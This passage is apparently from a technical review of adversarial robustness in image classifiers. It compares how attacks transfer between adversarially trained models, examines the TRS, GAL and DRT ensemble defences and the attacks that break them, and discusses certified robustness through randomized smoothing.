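*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, from July 2026, examined this problem by comparing ordinary and adversarially trained versions of four ImageNet architectures. Many gradient values in the adversarially trained versions are close to zero, so the paper replaced each gradient with a map that marks every colour value as +1 if raising it would increase the loss, −1 if raising it would decrease the loss, and 0 if raising it would barely change the loss. It then averaged the cosine similarity between two models' maps over 100 images.

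The similarity was near zero between two ordinary models and between an ordinary model and an adversarially trained one. It was consistently positive between adversarially trained models, even those with different architectures. The paper concludes that training for robustness leaves models sensitive in the same regions, so an attacker who can break one has a useful source for attacking the others.

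When each pixel value could change by at most 4/255, attacks between different adversarially trained models succeeded on 5.8% of images on average. White-box attacks on the same models succeeded on only 14% to 42%, so the paper also divides each transfer rate by the target's white-box rate. This ratio was 32% for examples made on the adversarially trained Swin-B and tested on the adversarially trained ViT-B, and about 1% for examples made on an ordinary ResNet-50 and tested on its adversarially trained counterpart.

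The effect was stronger in systems that answer questions about images. With two adversarially trained image encoders, FARE and SimCLIP, attacks made through FARE fooled the SimCLIP system on 11.6% of questions, nearly as many as the 12.8% for white-box attacks, which had full access to that system. The two systems shared a language model, but attacks made through an ordinary encoder with the same language model never fooled the SimCLIP system.

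This doesn't mean the defender should have kept the ordinary model. The results at the larger limit of 16/255 include a comparison that keeps the same source, the adversarially trained Swin-B, and changes only the target's training.

| Target architecture | Ordinary version fooled | Adversarially trained version fooled |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.0% | 34.8% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 68.0% | 19.8% |
| ViT-B | 71.4% | 54.6% |

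The adversarially trained targets resisted better than the ordinary ones in all three cases, even though their sensitivity maps were more like the source's. That similarity made them more vulnerable than their white-box robustness alone would suggest. A large perturbation from a robust source can damage the image enough to confuse almost any ordinary classifier, so these figures probably overstate how much shared sensitivity matters for the ordinary targets. At 4/255 the advantage of adversarial training is less clear, since three other adversarially trained sources fooled the adversarially trained ResNet-50 on about 7% of images, while the adversarially trained ResNet-50 fooled the ordinary ResNet-50 on 5.6%.

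### What the studies compare

Much of the disagreement comes from treating different comparisons as answers to one question.

| Evidence | Model whose smoothness or robustness varied | Outcome | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zimmer and Karame, learning rates | Target | Robust accuracy | Fell as curvature rose |
| Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, attacks between members | Source and target together | Share of successful attacks that transferred | Not measured |
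| Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, attacks from outside | Target, and source separately | Robust accuracy of the ensemble | Reduced by a penalty in some ensembles |
| *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* | Source, target or both | Attack success, also relative to white-box success | Rose when both were adversarially trained |

These findings are compatible. Smoother members can have fewer weaknesses but share more of those that remain, and a less smooth target can resist attacks from differently trained sources because its gradients no longer match those of the sources. Zhang and colleagues' argument that a smoother source produces examples that transfer better is also compatible with either choice by the defender, since the attacker chooses the source.

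No study here varied the target's curvature while holding its gradient similarity to the source fixed. Current evidence favours adversarial training where a defender can accept its drawbacks. Making an ordinary model less smooth looks useful mainly against attackers who can't query it and don't know how it was trained.

### An experiment that could settle the question

A direct test would be to train target models at several levels of curvature and, at each level, several levels of gradient similarity to a fixed group of source models. Experimenters can control gradient similarity to some degree, as with the pairs of small networks that had parallel and perpendicular gradients. The targets would need similar clean accuracy and gradient size, and the curvature measurements would have to cover the whole attack radius. Experimenters should measure both robust accuracy and the share of successful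 source attacks that transfer, at several radii.

The one-step inequality predicts that smoothing the target will help the attacker when the gradients align well and help the defender when they are nearly perpendicular. If Zimmer and Karame are right that lack of smoothness itself protects the target, less smooth targets should resist transferred attacks better even when the cosine similarity between gradients is held fixed. If that advantage disappears, the protection came from low similarity, and a defender could reduce similarity directly while keeping the smoothness that helps against query-based attacks.

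The experiment should also include new source models, some trained with default settings and others trained exactly as the target was. If the sources that match a less smooth target fooled it about as often as default sources fool a default target, the less smooth target's protection would depend on the attacker not knowing its training settings.

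## Whether ensembles trained on these principles resist attack

A defender who trains an ensemble controls every model in the transfer bounds and can train them to have less similar gradients. *TRS* did this, and its ensembles withstood strong attacks better than those of six earlier methods. However, most of the gain seems to have come from making gradients smaller rather than less similar. A later attack designed for ensembles also showed that standard tests had overstated the robustness of such defences.

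### Why low transfer between members should help

If three models classify each image by majority vote, an attacker has to fool at least two of them with the same perturbation. *Synergy-of-Experts* (2022) describes each model as having its own vulnerable area, with the vote failing only where these areas overlap.

*TRS* measured how often an attack on one member fooled another on CIFAR-10, with changes limited to 0.04 per colour value. The average was 98% among three ordinary models, so the extra members added almost no protection. It was 23% among three models trained with the paper's method. An attack aimed at one of these members would then fool at least one of the other two on at most 46% of images.

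An attacker with white-box access can search for a perturbation that fools two members at once. The upper bound in *TRS* covers this case because it holds for every perturbation within the radius. In a three-member ensemble, if the transfer probability is at most 20% for each of the three pairs, the majority vote fails on at most 60% of images, plus those that some member already gets wrong.

This argument doesn't work for ensembles that average their members' confidences, as the one in *TRS* does. Suppose there are two labels and an attack leaves three members with confidences of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.05 in the correct label. The average is 0.42, so the ensemble is wrong, even though the attack fooled only one member and so doesn't count as a transfer between any pair.

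### Penalising only the cosine

GAL, which Kariyappa and Qureshi proposed in 2019, adds a penalty on gradient similarity to ordinary training. If S_ij is the cosine between the input gradients of members i and j at a training image, the penalty is

log Σ exp(S_ij)

where the sum runs over all pairs. The exponential gives the most closely aligned pair the greatest weight. With three members and cosines of 0.9, 0 and 0, a small reduction in the largest cosine lowers the penalty about 2.5 times as much as the same reduction in either of the others.

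The penalty is smallest when the gradients of a two-member ensemble point in opposite directions, or when those of a three-member ensemble are 120 degrees apart. If the gradients are also equally long, they add up to zero, so a one-step attack would have no direction to follow at that image, even if each member's loss were steep.

This protects against very small perturbations, but the penalty applies only at the training images and doesn't stop the gradients from changing direction nearby. The jagged decision regions that *TRS* found in GAL ensembles suggest that they do change direction. Unlike a one-step attack, a multi-step attack can follow these changes.

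### The two penalties in TRS

*TRS* replaces the cosine with its absolute value, so the penalty is smallest for perpendicular gradients. It then adds a penalty on gradient size. For a pair of members F and G and a training image x, the combined penalty is

P_FG = a|S(x)| + b · max (‖∇ℓ_F(x̂)‖ + ‖∇ℓ_G(x̂)‖)

where a and b are weights and the maximum is over all points x̂ within a set per-pixel distance of x. The full training loss is the members' average cross-entropy plus the average of P over all pairs:

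(1/N) Σ CE_i + [2/(N(N − 1))] Σ P_ij

The training procedure can't find the maximum exactly, so it takes six gradient steps from x towards a point where the two gradients are longest, and penalises their lengths there. The search distance starts small and grows during training. One pass through CIFAR-10 took about 1,290 seconds on a single graphics card, compared with 140 for GAL, so training a three-member ensemble for 200 passes takes about three days.

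The penalty applies to the cosine only at training images, while the theorems use the cosine at every input. The paper's "smoothness loss" limits the gradient size B, not β.

Limiting B protects an ensemble even without low transfer. Suppose each member's loss gradient has a length of at most 1 wherever every pixel value is within 0.01 of the original image. On CIFAR-10, a perturbation within that limit has a Euclidean length of at most 0.55, so it can raise each member's loss by at most 0.55. If every member starts with a loss of 0.1, none can exceed 0.65. This is below the 0.693 needed for a mistake, so the ensemble stays correct even if its members are identical.

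### The original results

The CIFAR-10 experiments used three ResNet-20 models per ensemble. The strongest competitor was DVERGE, which trains each member to correctly classify images altered to mislead another member. The table gives robust accuracy under white-box attacks on the whole ensemble, with a limit on the change to each colour value. The 50-step attack made five attempts per image from random starting points.

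| Training | One step, 0.02 | 50 steps, 0.01 | 50 steps, 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAL | 19.2% | 8.3% | 0.6% |
| DVERGE | 63.8% | 37.1% | 10.5% |
| Absolute-cosine penalty only | 56.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Cosine penalty, gradient size at the training image | 35.8% | 15.7% | 0.5% |
| Full TRS | 44.2% | 50.5% | 15.1% |

Full TRS did best under both 50-step attacks, although its accuracy on clean images was only 86.7%, compared with 91.9% for DVERGE and 94.1% for an ordinary ensemble. The lead was wider on MNIST, where TRS had 85% robust accuracy under the 50-step attack at a limit of 0.15, against 29% for DVERGE.

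The one-step attack overstates the robustness of the ensemble trained with the cosine penalty alone. The ensemble kept 56.1% accuracy under that attack at 0.02, but the 50-step attack fooled it on every image at 0.01. Every perturbation allowed at 0.01 is also allowed at 0.02, so its true robust accuracy at 0.02 must also be zero, and the one-step attack failed to find perturbations that exist. Even AdaBoost, a classical way of building ensembles that was not designed to resist attacks, did slightly better, keeping 2.1% under the 50-step attack at 0.01.

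*TRS* also tested attacks transferred from outside the ensemble, using ordinary ensembles of three, five and eight models as sources. The attacker had 18 attempts per image, and the attack counted as successful if any one of them worked.

| Training | Limit 0.01 | Limit 0.02 | Limit 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| GAL | 74.6% | 58.9% | 22.0% |
| DVERGE | 83.3% | 69.0% | 28.2% |
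| TRS | 82.3% | 76.1% | 55.0% |

GAL held up quite well in this test, with 58.9% accuracy at a limit of 0.02, even though the white-box attack left it with 0.6%. Zimmer and Karame's less smooth targets showed a similar contrast between transfer and query attacks. The test doesn't show how any of these ensembles would fare against sources trained like the target. Such sources removed most of the benefit of clipping in Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues' experiments.

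### Dissimilar gradients or short ones

An appendix to *TRS* removes one penalty at a time, which helps to separate the two explanations.

| Penalties used | CIFAR-10, 50 steps, 0.02 | MNIST, 50 steps, 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine only | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gradient size only | 13.8% | 80.7% |
| Both | 15.1% | 85.1% |

The gradient-size penalty alone accounts for more than 90% of the robust accuracy on both datasets. Adding the cosine penalty raises robust accuracy by 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 4.4 on MNIST. Repeating the attack ten times on the same CIFAR-10 ensemble gave results between 14.8% and 15.8%, so randomness in the attack probably doesn't explain the CIFAR-10 gain. But retraining the ensemble could easily change the result by more than a point, and the paper reports no test of that.

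The cosine penalty did more against the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for a small change that succeeds instead of working within a fixed limit on its size. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under this attack was 43.0% with the gradient-size penalty alone and 58.1% with both penalties. So gradient dissimilarity may matter, but how much depends on the attack. The main text of *TRS* says the smoothness loss contributes "slightly more" than the similarity loss, which understates the gap in the 50-step results.

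Robust accuracy depends heavily on where the training procedure measures gradient size. With the cosine penalty present in both cases, penalising the largest gradients near each training image, instead of the gradient at the image itself, raised robust accuracy from 15.7% to 50.5% at a perturbation limit of 0.01. Adversarial training also searches near each image, but it looks for points with high loss instead of large gradients.

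The transfer rates also suggest that low transfer between members is not the main source of robustness. At a limit of 0.04 on CIFAR-10, attacks transferred between DVERGE members 14% of the time on average, compared with 23% for TRS. On MNIST, the averages were 17% for DVERGE and 30% for TRS. Yet DVERGE did worse than TRS under the 50-step attacks on both datasets.

These rates come from attacks on one member at a time, so they are weak evidence of how well the whole ensemble resists attack. With half the perturbation limit, the 50-step attack reduced the TRS ensemble's robust accuracy to 15%.

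The ablation doesn't include a single model trained with the gradient-size penalty, so we can't tell how much an ensemble adds once its members have small gradients. The orthogonalised ensembles of Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues are better evidence that dissimilarity helps, because the clipping stayed the same, although their penalty doesn't act on the cosine between input gradients.

*TRS* also compared its method with adversarial training, counting only images that the ensemble classified correctly before the attack. The first row below is an estimate, obtained by dividing the earlier robust accuracy by the clean accuracy of 86.7%.

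| Training on CIFAR-10 | 50 steps, 0.01 | 50 steps, 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| TRS penalties | about 58% | about 17% |
| Adversarial training | 88.4% | 76.1% |
| Both | 90.7% | 76.6% |

The adversarially trained ensemble did far better at 0.02, and adding the TRS penalties improved it by only half a percentage point. Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, which this way of counting does not reflect. But even if the adversarially trained ensemble classified only 70% of clean images correctly, its robust accuracy over all images would still be about 53%, compared with 15% for TRS.

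The one exception was on MNIST, where the adversarially trained ensemble scored 8.1% and the combination scored 98.5% against transfer attacks with a limit of 0.40, twice the limit used in training. The TRS penalties may therefore help most when attacks exceed the limit used in adversarial training.

### A stronger attack on ensembles

Robust accuracy under a particular attack is only an upper bound on true robustness, because a better attack might succeed where that one failed. *TRS* illustrates this with ADP, an earlier method that encourages ensemble members to spread their remaining confidence over different wrong labels. On CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 0.01, lengthening the attack from 50 steps to 1,000 reduced ADP's robust accuracy from 9.0% to 2.9%, while the TRS ensemble's fell only from 50.5% to 50.2%.

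A stable score is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a better attack. All those steps follow the gradient of the ensemble's combined loss, which can be a poor guide when the members are trained to have dissimilar gradients. If three members' gradients are perpendicular and equally long, their average is only 58% as long as each one, and it is shorter still if some of them partly oppose one another.

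Yu, Gao and Xu (2022), in *MORA*, built an attack for ensembles and tested it on ADP, GAL, DVERGE and TRS, among other defences. All the recent defences they examined were less robust than earlier tests had suggested, by varying amounts. Most had zero or near-zero robust accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.02 on CIFAR-10, and at 0.01 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The result held whether the ensembles averaged confidences, voted, or added up their raw scores.

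They blame the overestimates on averaging confidences, which can leave an attacker with little usable gradient, and on diversified gradients that counteract one another. They also found that an ensemble that sums its members' raw scores can be wrong when most of its members are right. The example with confidences of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.05 has the same gap, so a defence can reduce transfer between members without making the ensemble much safer.

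The TRS paper reported only 15% at a limit of 0.02 on CIFAR-10, so the near-zero results at that limit are a smaller reversal than they might seem. They also do not contradict the 50% it reported at 0.01. Both limits are smaller than the 8/255 (about 0.031) that many robustness tests use. For GAL and DVERGE, the original robustness figures were too optimistic even at 0.01.

*CARE* (2024) similarly found that, in security applications of machine learning, an adaptive attack, designed with the defence in mind, easily defeats a simple ensemble defence. It also proposed a form of adversarial training as the remedy, with the ensemble's members weighted to make the combination as robust as possible.

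### Conditions for a certifiably robust ensemble

A certificate covers every perturbation within a radius, so a certified defence would not need retesting against new attacks within that radius. *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2021) looks for conditions under which an ensemble is certifiably robust. Several of the researchers also worked on TRS, but this paper's theorem deals with the averaged prediction directly, so it doesn't need a transfer probability.

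Take an ensemble that gives its members equal weight. A member's margin over a wrong label is its confidence in the correct label minus its confidence in the wrong one. Let m be the members' average margin at an input x, and let g be the length of the average of their margin gradients. If every member's confidences are β-smooth, no perturbation shorter than r changes the ensemble's correct answer provided that, for every wrong label,

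g ≤ m/r − βr

and the ensemble can be robust within r only if, for every wrong label,

g ≤ m/r + βr

Both conditions follow from the Taylor inequality. A margin is the difference between two β-smooth functions, so its gradient changes by at most 2β per unit of distance, and the error of its linear approximation over a distance r is at most βr². A step of length r therefore lowers the average margin by at most rg + βr², and a step of that length directly opposite the averaged gradient lowers it by at least rg − βr².

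For example, suppose two members each have a margin of 0.2 and a margin gradient of length 0.48, and r = 0.5. The two limits on g are 0.36 and 0.44 when β = 0.08, and 0.2 and 0.6 when β = 0.4.

| Cosine between margin gradients | g | β = 0.08 | β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | not robust | undecided |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | undecided | undecided |
| 0 | 0.34 | robust | undecided |

Neither member is robust by itself, since each has a gradient of 0.48 and the limit is 0.44. Their average is robust when their gradients are perpendicular. This supports diversity much more clearly than the transfer bounds do, but it again depends on smoothness, because at β = 0.4 the theorem is inconclusive in all three cases.

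Yang and colleagues describe diverse gradients and large confidence margins as "sufficient and necessary" for certified robustness. This claim is stronger than the theorem, which limits only the length of the averaged gradient. If both members had gradients of length 0.3, the ensemble would be robust at β = 0.08 even if the gradients were parallel. The theorem also leaves a gap of 2βr between the sufficient condition and the necessary one.

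### From the theorem to a certificate

Ordinary networks have too large a β for these conditions to be useful. Yang and colleagues therefore average each member's confidences over random Gaussian noise added to the image. They prove that if the noise has standard deviation s per colour value, the averaged confidences are β-smooth with β = 2/s². This β is finite even for a ReLU network.

β is still too large for the radii they care about. Since g can't be negative and a margin can't exceed 1, the sufficient condition requires βr² to be at most 1, which limits r to about 0.71s. Their largest noise level was s = 1, but they report certificates at radii of 2 and above, where the theorem can neither certify an ensemble nor rule it out. They acknowledge that the conditions become coarse as r grows, and cite their experiments as evidence that training based on these conditions still works.

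The certificates come from randomized smoothing, an established technique that treats the whole ensemble as a single classifier. It classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. If that answer has probability p under the noise, no perturbation shorter than

s Φ⁻¹(p)

can change it, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With s = 0.5 and p = 0.9, for instance, the radius is 0.64. Because p has to be estimated from samples, the certificate carries a small chance of error, set here at 0.1%.

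The theorem serves as a guide for training the members. For each pair of members that both classify a noisy training image correctly, Diversity Regularized Training (DRT) penalises the length of the sum of their margin gradients and rewards large margins. The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 images that the smoothed classifiers provably get right when their members are trained with a form of adversarial training adapted to smoothing.

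| Classifier | Radius 0 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.25 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 68.9% | 45.7% | 28.5% | 15.7% |
| Average of three | 71.8% | 48.5% | 29.6% | 16.0% |
| Average of three with DRT | 72.6% | 50.5% | 36.0% | 20.3% |

Simply averaging three models added at most three points at these radii. DRT added another 6.4 points at a radius of 1.25. On ImageNet, DRT raised certified accuracy at a radius of 2 from 28.4% to 30.4% but lowered accuracy at radius 0 from 55.2% to 49.8%.

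It isn't clear that diversity produced these gains. The gradient penalty accounted for most of them at larger radii, but it shrinks when the gradients get shorter as well as when they diverge. For example, halving two gradients halves the length of their sum without changing the angle between them. Yang and colleagues see this as a strength of the penalty, since it balances the two effects. But because the penalty combines them, their experiments, like those in *TRS*, don't isolate the effect of the angle.

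### Reduced variance as another explanation

*Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2022) explains the certified gains of ensembles differently. Under noise, each member's confidences fluctuate, and averaging several members reduces the fluctuation. This raises p, the probability of the most common answer, which enlarges the certified radius.

Suppose there are two labels and each member's margin under noise follows a normal distribution with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.2. The correct answer then has a probability of 84%, and the certified radius is s. If the margins of three members have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, their average has a standard deviation of 0.163, and the radius grows to 1.22s. With a correlation of 0.9, it grows only to 1.04s. High correlation between members would therefore explain why ordinary ensembles gained so little.

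The two explanations partly agree, because if each margin were a linear function of the input, the correlation between two members' margins under noise would equal the cosine between their gradients. But noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 per value moves a CIFAR-10 image a distance of about 14, and no ordinary network is close to linear over such a distance. The correlation between members' outputs under noise may therefore be a better measure of useful diversity than the angle between their gradients at the clean image.

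### Certified and tested robustness compared

The certificates use Euclidean distance. By the conversion given earlier, a radius of 0.75 covers every attack on CIFAR-10 that changes each value by at most 0.01, and a radius of 1.25 covers changes of up to 0.02.

| Limit per value | TRS, tested with 50 steps | One smoothed model, certified | Three with DRT, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.5% | at least 45.7% | at least 50.5% |
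| 0.02 | 15.1% | at least 28.5% | at least 36.0% |

At 0.01, the DRT ensemble is guaranteed to match the score that TRS achieved against one attack. At 0.02, even the single smoothed model is guaranteed almost twice the TRS score. The comparison isn't entirely fair because TRS used much smaller networks. TRS also had a clean accuracy of 86.7%, while the smoothed classifiers reached at most 73% and must classify many noisy copies of each image. The certified figures at different radii may also come from different noise levels, so a single classifier may not achieve all of them.
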